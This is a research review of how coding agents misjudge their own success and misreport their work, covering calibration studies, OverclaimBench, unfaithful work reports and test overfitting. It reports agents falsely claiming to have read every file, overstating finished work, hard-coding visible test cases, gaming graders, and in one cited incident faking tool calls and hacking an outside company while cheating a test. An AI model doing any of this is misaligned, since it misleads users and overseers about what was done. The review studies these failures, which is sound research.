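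Spiess and colleagues made the first systematic study of calibration in code-generating models. They tested Codex (an early OpenAI model, not the later agent of the same name), GPT-3.5 and the open model CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing lines and fixing bugs. Codex was well calibrated about the next token, which it was trained to predict. But without correction, the models were generally poorly calibrated about whether a whole function, line or fix was right.

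### Agents that expect to succeed

A model working as an agent can read the project and think at length before estimating the chance that its code is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the estimates more accurate. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. For each model, separate agents running that same model then estimated the chance of success. These agents could read files but not run code.

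One agent gave its estimate before the work began, using only the task description and the project. Another watched the run and gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. A third reviewed the finished patch. A fourth also reviewed the patch, but was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
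| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after hunting for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average in the table is far too high. The ordinary reviewers' Brier scores were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Always stating the base rate, which is how often the model usually succeeds, would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, so users would have done better to rely on that rate than on the reviewers.

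Faulty hidden tests may have caused some of the failures. In BOBA-Bench, a model attributed about one failure in six to the tests. If the same share applied here, GPT's real success rate would be about 46%, still well below the 73% it predicted.

Seeing the finished patch did not improve the ranking, and may have made it worse. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that judged the task in advance gave it a 45% chance of success, because success depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer saw a tidy patch, wrote that the "logic seems sound" and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard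 the task was.

Confidence usually fell as the models worked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so the drop was not a useful sign of failure. Gemini was a partial exception, since its estimates became better at distinguishing successes from failures between the first checkpoint and the second (AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64).

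Prompting agents to hunt for bugs helped most with the overall level of their estimates. In a task for the website Open Library, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug hunter traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the change 25%. The patch failed. For Claude and Gemini, the bug hunters lowered their estimates more for failing patches than for passing ones, though not by enough to rule out chance. For GPT, they lowered both by about the same amount, so the prompt didn't help the agent tell failing patches from passing ones. Bug hunting also more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

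A bias towards one's own work doesn't explain these results. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own.

### Measurements on newer models

Companies have since replaced all three models. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, published in October 2026, used runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on 306 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to compare a structured method of estimating confidence with asking a GPT model for a figure. The structured method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.115, so its confidence levels were much closer to actual success rates. But it raised AUROC by only 0.006, which means it was barely better at telling good patches from bad ones. This is consistent with BOBA-Bench, where models judged finished code poorly.

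Newer models are overconfident on some tasks but not others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models from six companies on questions about financial documents, and some of those models on an easy quiz about charts. On the quiz, GPT-5.6's stated confidence averaged 98% and its accuracy was 97%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. On the hardest document questions, which required five linked look-ups in a folder full of irrelevant files, the models were right between 38% and 71% of the time. Sánchez reports that their stated confidence on these questions was the same whether they were right or wrong.

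This is a small study by one company, and it didn't involve code. But it suggests why users might come to trust a model's confidence too much. The confidence figures are accurate on easy questions, which are also the easiest for people to check.

### Tools, security and rare languages

Tools can raise or lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, using only questions it got wrong every time. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 88% without a search tool to 95% after training to use one. On a set of competition maths problems, it fell from 97% without a code interpreter to 87% after training to use one. They argue that search results are noisy but look like evidence, whereas running code gives definite feedback that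 can contradict the model.

The search questions and the maths problems differ in more than the tool, so the tool may not be the whole explanation. An average confidence of 87% is also very high for answers that are all wrong. Coding agents get definite feedback only on the cases they test, and in BOBA-Bench a passing test run was weak evidence that the code was right.

Security flaws are a particular worry because insecure code often works normally until someone attacks it. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks that invite security flaws. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its ordinary tests and resisted an attack. About 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs met this standard. A third of all its programs were insecure ones to which it gave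 at least 80% confidence when asked.

However, the prompt told the models to assume that the code passed its ordinary tests, while the grading counted code that failed those tests as insecure. Some of the apparent overconfidence about security was therefore overconfidence about whether the code worked. In a direct comparison, all three models were worse calibrated about whether their code worked than about whether it was secure.

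Siddiq and colleagues also calculated confidence as the share of 20 sampled programs per task that passed the tests. This confidence matched the pass rate by construction, so its ECE was almost zero. Nobody could calculate it without already having the tests.

Calibration was much worse in realistic projects. When the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in existing software, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.41 on short programs to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.16 to 0.72 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are old and small by late-2026 standards, but a user who had learned to trust their estimates on short programs would have been badly misled on these repairs.

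The main study covering rare programming languages is *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), named after the idea that unskilled people overestimate themselves the most. It gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 languages, such as which variables in Perl begin with a dollar sign. It measured overconfidence as the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. Overconfidence was highest in languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, where the models did badly. In Python and JavaScript, they were well calibrated or underconfident.

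The comparison with human psychology may be unnecessary. A model that answered "90%" to every question would be overconfident by 50 points in a language where it was right 40% of the time, and not at all in one where it was right 90% of the time. It would show the whole pattern just by failing to adjust its confidence, even if it didn't misjudge rare languages in particular. According to the study, the effect might be purely statistical, and it is much weaker when models write code than when they answer questions. Whatever the cause, a user who asks for a COBOL program gets about as much reassurance as one who asks for Python, even though the COBOL program is less likely to be right.

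### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to the two stages of model training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can only get them right if they appear often enough in that text. According to the paper's theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives will be wrong. The exact name of an obscure setting, as in the qutebrowser task, also follows no pattern.

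The second stage should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading does the opposite. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

answer: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

When a benchmark grades answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", a model scores better on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above zero, even if it is only 1%. Developers who select or train models for high scores on such benchmarks will end up with models that always answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a patch passes its unit tests.

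They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. An agent with an 80% chance of being right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point for submitting its patch and should hand the task back instead. With a 95% chance, it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should submit. (For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, not two as the paper has it.)

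The argument is sound, but for code it explains only why an agent submits a patch it is unsure about, not why it hides its uncertainty. A benchmark that only runs tests gives a patch the same score whether the agent's note reads "I am 40% sure of this" or "this is complete and correct". Right-or-wrong grading neither penalizes nor rewards stating uncertainty, so the rest of the agent's training can determine how confident it sounds.

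The evidence for code comes mostly from training experiments. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on right-or-wrong rewards makes models excessively confident in their wrong answers. Training accuracy and calibration as separate goals reduced this overconfidence in both maths and code generation without lowering accuracy. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also improved calibration in both areas, and the paper concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from a reward for correctness and "has to be trained for". OpenAI's GPT-4, an earlier model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but less so after the second.

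These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that grading made any particular commercial agent overconfident. Companies publish little about how they train their models, and they also reward things other than correctness, including what human raters like.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One way to train calibration is to make it part of the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model gives an answer together with a confidence q. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

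reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

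A poorly weighted reward can favor wrong answers. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of the confidence term to make the model more careful. The best expected reward for a real attempt becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is −0.12 for a hard question with p = 0.3. The model could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit badly designed rewards, and that they lose accuracy mainly on harder questions.

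Xuan and colleagues designed their reward so that any right answer scores more than any wrong one. In their search agents, it cut ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. The gain in AUROC means the agents got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just lowering all their confidence scores. It is unknown whether the reward would work as well for agents that write large programs.

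### What recalibration can repair

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can correct its figures. Platt scaling, the standard method, takes past forecasts p with known outcomes and finds the two numbers a and b that make the corrected forecasts fit best:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln p + b))

Platt scaling can correct the overall level of a model's confidence very well. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Having the model look for bugs had only lowered it to 0.30.

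But as long as *a* is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. GPT's corrected reviews reflect how often its patches fail, but they don't identify which patches will fail any better than before. The same is true of the 20 patches from the start of this section. A perfect correction would change the 90% forecasts to 60% and the 60% forecasts to 50%. This would reduce the ECE from 0.20 to zero, but the Brier score would only fall to 0.245, almost the same as the 0.2475 from always stating the base rate.

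A correction can also be right on average but wrong for every kind of task. For example, it might leave a model overconfident about cryptography and underconfident about sorting functions, with the two errors cancelling out. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, therefore corrected the confidence figures separately for groups of problems, such as those sharing a programming language or level of complexity. Compared with ordinary recalibration, this improved the skill score by up to 0.37, on a scale where always forecasting the base rate scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 1. Unlike Platt scaling, their method can change the order of the forecasts, because it adds information missing from the model's own figure.

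Users can also set a confidence cut-off and reject any code that scores below it. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* cites a 2025 study by Sharma and David in which this nearly eliminated incorrect code, even though uncertainty and correctness were only weakly related. A strict enough cut-off will always do this, since rejecting everything leaves no incorrect code. But with an AUROC near 0.55, it also rejects nearly as large a share of the correct code as of the incorrect code.

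On long tasks, an agent can be well calibrated on every request and still produce a chain of changes that probably contains a mistake. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that a single figure at the end of a run can't show where the work became unreliable. A user who sees a low figure for a chain of 20 changes learns that something is probably wrong, but not which change to inspect.

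Recalibration also requires past results from similar work. A company that has run thousands of agent patches through good tests can use the results to correct the agent's confidence in its next patch to the same software. Someone who asks for a compiler for a new programming language has no such results, and a correction fitted to Python functions would probably leave the agent's confidence much too high.

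## False reports of finished work

An agent can report what it did without guessing, because the harness records every tool call. The model still has that record when it writes the report, unless the harness has condensed the conversation. By contrast, an agent that overestimates the chance that its code is right is guessing about tests it has not seen.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to check 240 mathematical proofs. The agent opened one, then told the user it had read all 240 in full.

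This differs from an honest coding mistake such as the faulty sorting function, where nothing in the agent's record showed the bug. Here, Sonnet 5 could have corrected its report by counting the files it had opened.

A report is an overclaim if it says the agent did more than it did, regardless of the agent's intent or the quality of its work. For example, an agent that reads half of a folder overclaims if it says that it read everything, even if it found every fault in the folder. An agent that hands over a broken program has not overclaimed if it accurately describes what it did.

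### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often language models falsely report finished work. In each of its five scenarios, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a company's cloud set-up (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), check proofs (240), and plan a software team's next block of work from its backlog (519).

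Each folder fits within the amount of text the models can take in at once. The largest fills 76% of the smallest model's limit, and the others fill 27% or less. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not encourage it to lie.

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios that involved code. This left 1,140 runs.

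A program counted a file as read if the output of an agent's tools contained at least one line that occurs only in that file. This rule is lenient, because a search that returns one such line of a long file counts as reading the whole file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They read every line in only 19.3% of runs.

Agents misled the user in 622 of the 774 incomplete reviews (80.4%). In 409 they claimed to have read everything, and in another 213 they did not mention that they had skipped files. They admitted it in the other 152. Skipping files is not dishonest in itself, since someone with 519 documents to review might sensibly search for the important ones.

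| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to have read everything | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
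| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

The models misled users in different ways. Opus 5 always described its coverage, but the description was false more often than true. In one run it wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", though it had never opened 46 of them. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap in its coverage. GPT-5.6-terra wrote in one report that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but a model can compile a file without reading it, and the agent had not opened 85 of them.

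Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete reviews into these groups. It saw the agent's report and the program's list of opened and unopened files, but not the transcript. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every case eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, both of which count as misleading. The model could still have made the same mistake all eight times, so this agreement does not show that its verdicts were correct.

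The scenarios are also harder than most requests. Smyth and colleagues designed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The agents were reviewing files rather than writing a program. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and Smyth and colleagues warn against generalising them to all agent work.

### What the skipped files contained

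Each scenario contained between one and four planted defects, so Smyth and colleagues could measure the effects of the gaps. In the infrastructure review, someone had switched off the automatic response to a fraud alarm. In one run, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read all of the roughly 100 files, but it had skipped 22, including the one with the alarm, and its report did not mention the defect.

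Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that opened every file. Unread files probably explain most of the difference. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. The scenarios also differ in difficulty and in how often agents skipped files, so the factor of 1.8 does not isolate the effect of skipping.

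Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%. A false claim of completeness therefore does not make a review worse than an equally incomplete honest one, but the user of the honest review knows that someone still has to look at the remaining files.

One possible remedy is to divide the reading among subagents. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and banned them in the other half. With subagents, the agents read more and reported 69.6% of the defects, compared with 49.9% without them. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

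With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The total number of misleading reports also matters to users, and it fell from 276 to 183 because so many more reviews were complete. The reviews that remained incomplete may also have differed in kind from those left incomplete without subagents. If a subagent wrongly reports that it has read its share, the main agent may repeat the claim with no evidence that it is false.

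### Reports from everyday programming

Studies of real programming sessions give a better idea of what users normally receive. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) searched SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. They looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

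In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's owners review before accepting. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch (a separate line of development) in the project's main repository, while the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent uploaded the work again under a different branch name, which didn't update the pull request either, before finding the right repository.

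The agent's actions were all real, and its record included the destination of the upload. This is typical of the 339 claims. Only 13 misstated whether or when the agent had acted, or what the action had changed. Far more often, an agent did some work and then claimed a result the work had not established. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

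Some of these errors are closer to coding mistakes than to overclaims. In 71 of the 339 claims, the agent said its code would do something that it failed to do under some condition, and the agent may not have noticed the failure. The 69.3% figure also covers only claims that users caught. Overstated success is probably overrepresented among these, because users soon notice when a supposedly finished feature doesn't work but have little reason to check the agent's explanation of a bug.

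Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and under six minutes, so a few bad cases raised the averages substantially.

Yang and colleagues also checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. The two figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues also counted small errors, such as an agent saying a to-do list had 14 items when it had ten.

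False reports seem to be rare on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of agent and model on a small project with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. OverclaimBench needed large folders to produce false reports, so the amount of work may matter more than the model.

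### Summaries that leave most of the work out

A report can also mislead by being short. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of their tool calls in the 5,851 sessions of SWE-chat. On average, the message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak sign that the code will need changes.

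The figure reflects the lengths of the sessions and reports more than the reports' honesty. The typical session had 59 actions, too many to list in a useful summary, and the typical report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 4/59 of such a log, or about 7%. A sentence such as "I updated all the handlers" would count as one action even if it accurately described twenty.

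Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. They applied simple matching rules first, then had a small Claude model judge whether the log supported each claim the rules could not settle. By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support. But when they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, the model and the human agreed only 56% of the time. The model had accepted 67% of these claims and the human 36%. The researchers published the failed check and drew no conclusion from the 35.3%. The failure does not undermine the one-in-eleven figure in the same way, because a judge that accepts too many claims can only make reports look more complete than they are.

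The judge's task in OverclaimBench was easier, because a program had already identified which files the agent had opened. Still, the failed check is a reason to be cautious about any rate of false claims that depends on a model's reading of a log.

Some of the claims that the human rejected plainly overstated what the agent had done. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files for certain words and never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request when it had only looked at the results of existing checks.

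### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Ryan Greenblatt spent months giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long and difficult projects, and found that they often skipped the harder parts, claimed to have finished, and gave a long list of accomplishments that implied a thorough job. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking and attributes it to training on tasks that are hard to check. Such training rewarded work that looked good to the grader, so the models learned habits that produce it. Greenblatt does not think the models are pursuing a hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging anything.

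A simple calculation illustrates the incentive. Suppose a grader gives one point to a review that claims to cover everything, half a point to one that admits a gap, and nothing to one that it catches in a false claim. If it catches a false claim with probability d, an agent that has skipped some files can expect:

false claim: (1 − d) × 1 + d × 0 = 1 − d

honest report: 0.5

The false claim has the higher expected score whenever d is below 0.5. A grader that is given only the final report will catch very few false claims, so training with it would teach the agent to make them. Rewarding false reports is worse than the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, in which the agent's report doesn't affect the score.

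Agents also try to appear successful by exploiting the grader or the test environment, and Desai and colleagues recorded such attempts in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon.

Smyth and colleagues describe another way in which training could produce false reports, even if graders never accepted one. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training never distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. A model that had learned only to report completion would have behaved correctly until it was given a task so tedious that it skipped the work. Better graders would not fix this, because training would have contained no false claims for them to catch. Training would have to include some tasks that the model is inclined to leave unfinished.

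According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims that its 2025 model o3 made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped on impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are possible but dull.

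Developers now look for this behaviour themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, which supports the innocent explanation for some of the false reports in the subagent experiment. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

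Anthropic reports that monitoring of its later model Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception, but that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often obeys instructions from the software around it to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from claiming, unprompted, to have finished. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than their system cards had suggested, partly because the projects were harder than most customers' requests.

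Greenblatt's evidence is one person's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparably demanding work. OverclaimBench tested newer models on different tasks and found that the problem was common.

### Lost context and abandoned plans

A model may also stop early because its conversation is nearing the maximum length. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before reaching that limit. Opus 4.6 can handle conversations five times as long and tended to stop later, after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Once a harness has condensed a long conversation, the model may no longer have the details it needs for an accurate report.

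Context limits can't explain much of the overclaiming in OverclaimBench. The files in the security audit come to about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest model's context limit. In one run, Fable 5 had ample room for all 100 files but opened only 41, claimed to have read the full source code, and missed all four planted defects.

Another possibility is that agents write their reports from the plan instead of the record. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it then reports all three steps, the report matches the plan better than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by reducing the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running:

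drift = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

Here |R| is the number of actions in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that occurs in both sequences in the same order. In the example, all three reported actions occur in the plan and two occur in the log, so the drift is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3.

The median drift across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports lean towards plans the agents have abandoned.

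Part of this rise follows from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and drift cannot be positive. Only sessions in which the agent departs from its plan can have positive drift, so some correlation would appear even if agents never looked at their plans while writing reports. The explanation that they do look at their plans is plausible, and it fits the agent that reported passing tests without running any, but the correlation is weak support for it.

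### Whether models know that their reports are false

Greenblatt observed that these models, when asked whether they completed all the instructions, typically answer at once that they did not. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked, while a model that had only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly.

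In one of these tasks, on the web framework Django, an agent realised that its change could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then returned on another device. It never mentioned this risk in its progress reports. The person using the agent could have learned about it by asking, but would have had no reason to.

These results show that the information was available to the agent, but not that the agent had it in mind when it wrote the report. A separate model that read the full record answered 92.7% of the questions, almost as many as the agent, so the agent's answers required only looking things up in the record. A question about a failed test directs the model to the relevant part of the record, whereas a request for a summary doesn't. Xu and colleagues were studying omissions, and an agent may leave out a fact because it seems unimportant. That explanation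 is much less convincing for an agent that opens one file and claims to have read 240.

In other cases the agent seems to have misread the material it was given. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof from the proof review and asked for the usual sign-off. When it approved the proof, it corrected the faulty step in its restatement without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the standard version, in which case it could have believed its own report.

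The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from a more extreme setting. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills. The agents expected the grader to inspect their transcripts, and some experimented with ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues recount that METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. An agent that fakes its record to fool a grader is being deliberately deceptive rather than careless in its summary, and comparing its report with that record would not expose the deception.

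## Can models find their own and each other's mistakes?

An agent's record can't expose a bug that the agent never noticed, so people who have no reference implementation and no time to test the program themselves often use language models to check it. They let the agent write tests, ask a second model to review the code, or compare several solutions to the same problem. Each method catches some errors but can miss others by repeating the misunderstanding that caused them.

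### Tests the agent writes itself

Models have little trouble inventing test inputs, but working out the correct outputs is harder. It takes the same understanding of the request as writing the program, so one misreading can make both the program and the test's expected output wrong.

A test can also require behavior that the specification doesn't. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had a fairly small model write test suites for 164 short Python problems, then ran each suite on a correct solution. The correct solution passed only 34 suites (21%). Another 15 suites crashed, and 115 ran normally but failed it. One of those 115 required the function to stop with an error where the specification called for none.

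Larger models have the same trouble. Cuadron and Gupta gave four models specifications from BOBA-Bench and asked them to write tests. Claude Fable 5's test suites accepted the developers' correct code most often, 56% of the time, while GPT-5.6's accepted it only 30% of the time. But Fable 5's suites also caught the smallest share of wrong implementations, 13%, compared with 84% for GLM-5.2's. The 13% comes from only 7 projects and the 84% from only 20.

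When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. If it changes the test, it may remove its only evidence of the bug. In BOBA-Bench, 59% of silent misses followed a run in which the agent's tests passed.

Tests written by someone who knows the right answers are more useful. Cuadron and Gupta found that success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 when the project included the developers' tests for earlier requests. The tests helped protect earlier work and also showed the models names and conventions that later requests relied on.

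### Passing the visible cases

Giving a coding agent correct tests solves only part of the problem, because it may build a program that passes those tests and does little else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark has 25 tasks that involve building or improving an AI agent, meaning a program that uses a language model for one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. Ten tasks start from an empty folder, ten add features to an existing product, and five involve raising the score of an agent that already works.

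For a new agent or a new feature, the builder receives written requirements and two example cases. During development it can submit versions and get scores and comments on the examples. A model then grades the finished program on six held-out cases, which also test requirements that the examples leave out.

Wang and colleagues ran five models in Codex, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best average was 19.1 points out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for new features. Eleven of the 50 attempts at a new agent scored at least 90 on the examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of them had hard-coded the two examples. More often, the program failed basic validity checks. This happened in 157 of 270 held-out runs of new agents, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

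Part of the gap is deliberate, since the held-out cases go beyond the examples, but the builders had all the requirements in writing. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten attempts at adding features, the feedback had even named a requirement that the finished program still violated.

The five improvement tasks are a better test of overfitting, because their visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some of this gap would appear even without overfitting, because the benchmark keeps the version with the highest visible score, which favours lucky ones. But luck doesn't explain the whole gap. On a benchmark called PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version recognised the visible types of task by keyword and followed prepared instructions for each, gaining 59.4 points on the visible cases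 and losing 15.1 on the held-out ones.

In a separate experiment with three attempts per condition, average scores rose with two examples but did not rise further with four. The average for translating papers was 0 with no examples, 34 with two and 33 with four. For making slides, it was 4, 34 and 15. Telling the builder to write further cases and run its program from start to finish raised one score by ten points and the other by two, which is within the normal variation between attempts.

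### Review by a second model

Reading the code of these failed agents would not have revealed the problem. A model scored the source code of every new agent, and it gave an average of 44.2 points to those that scored zero on the held-out cases and 45.8 to the rest. (These averages leave out the weakest builder, Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.)

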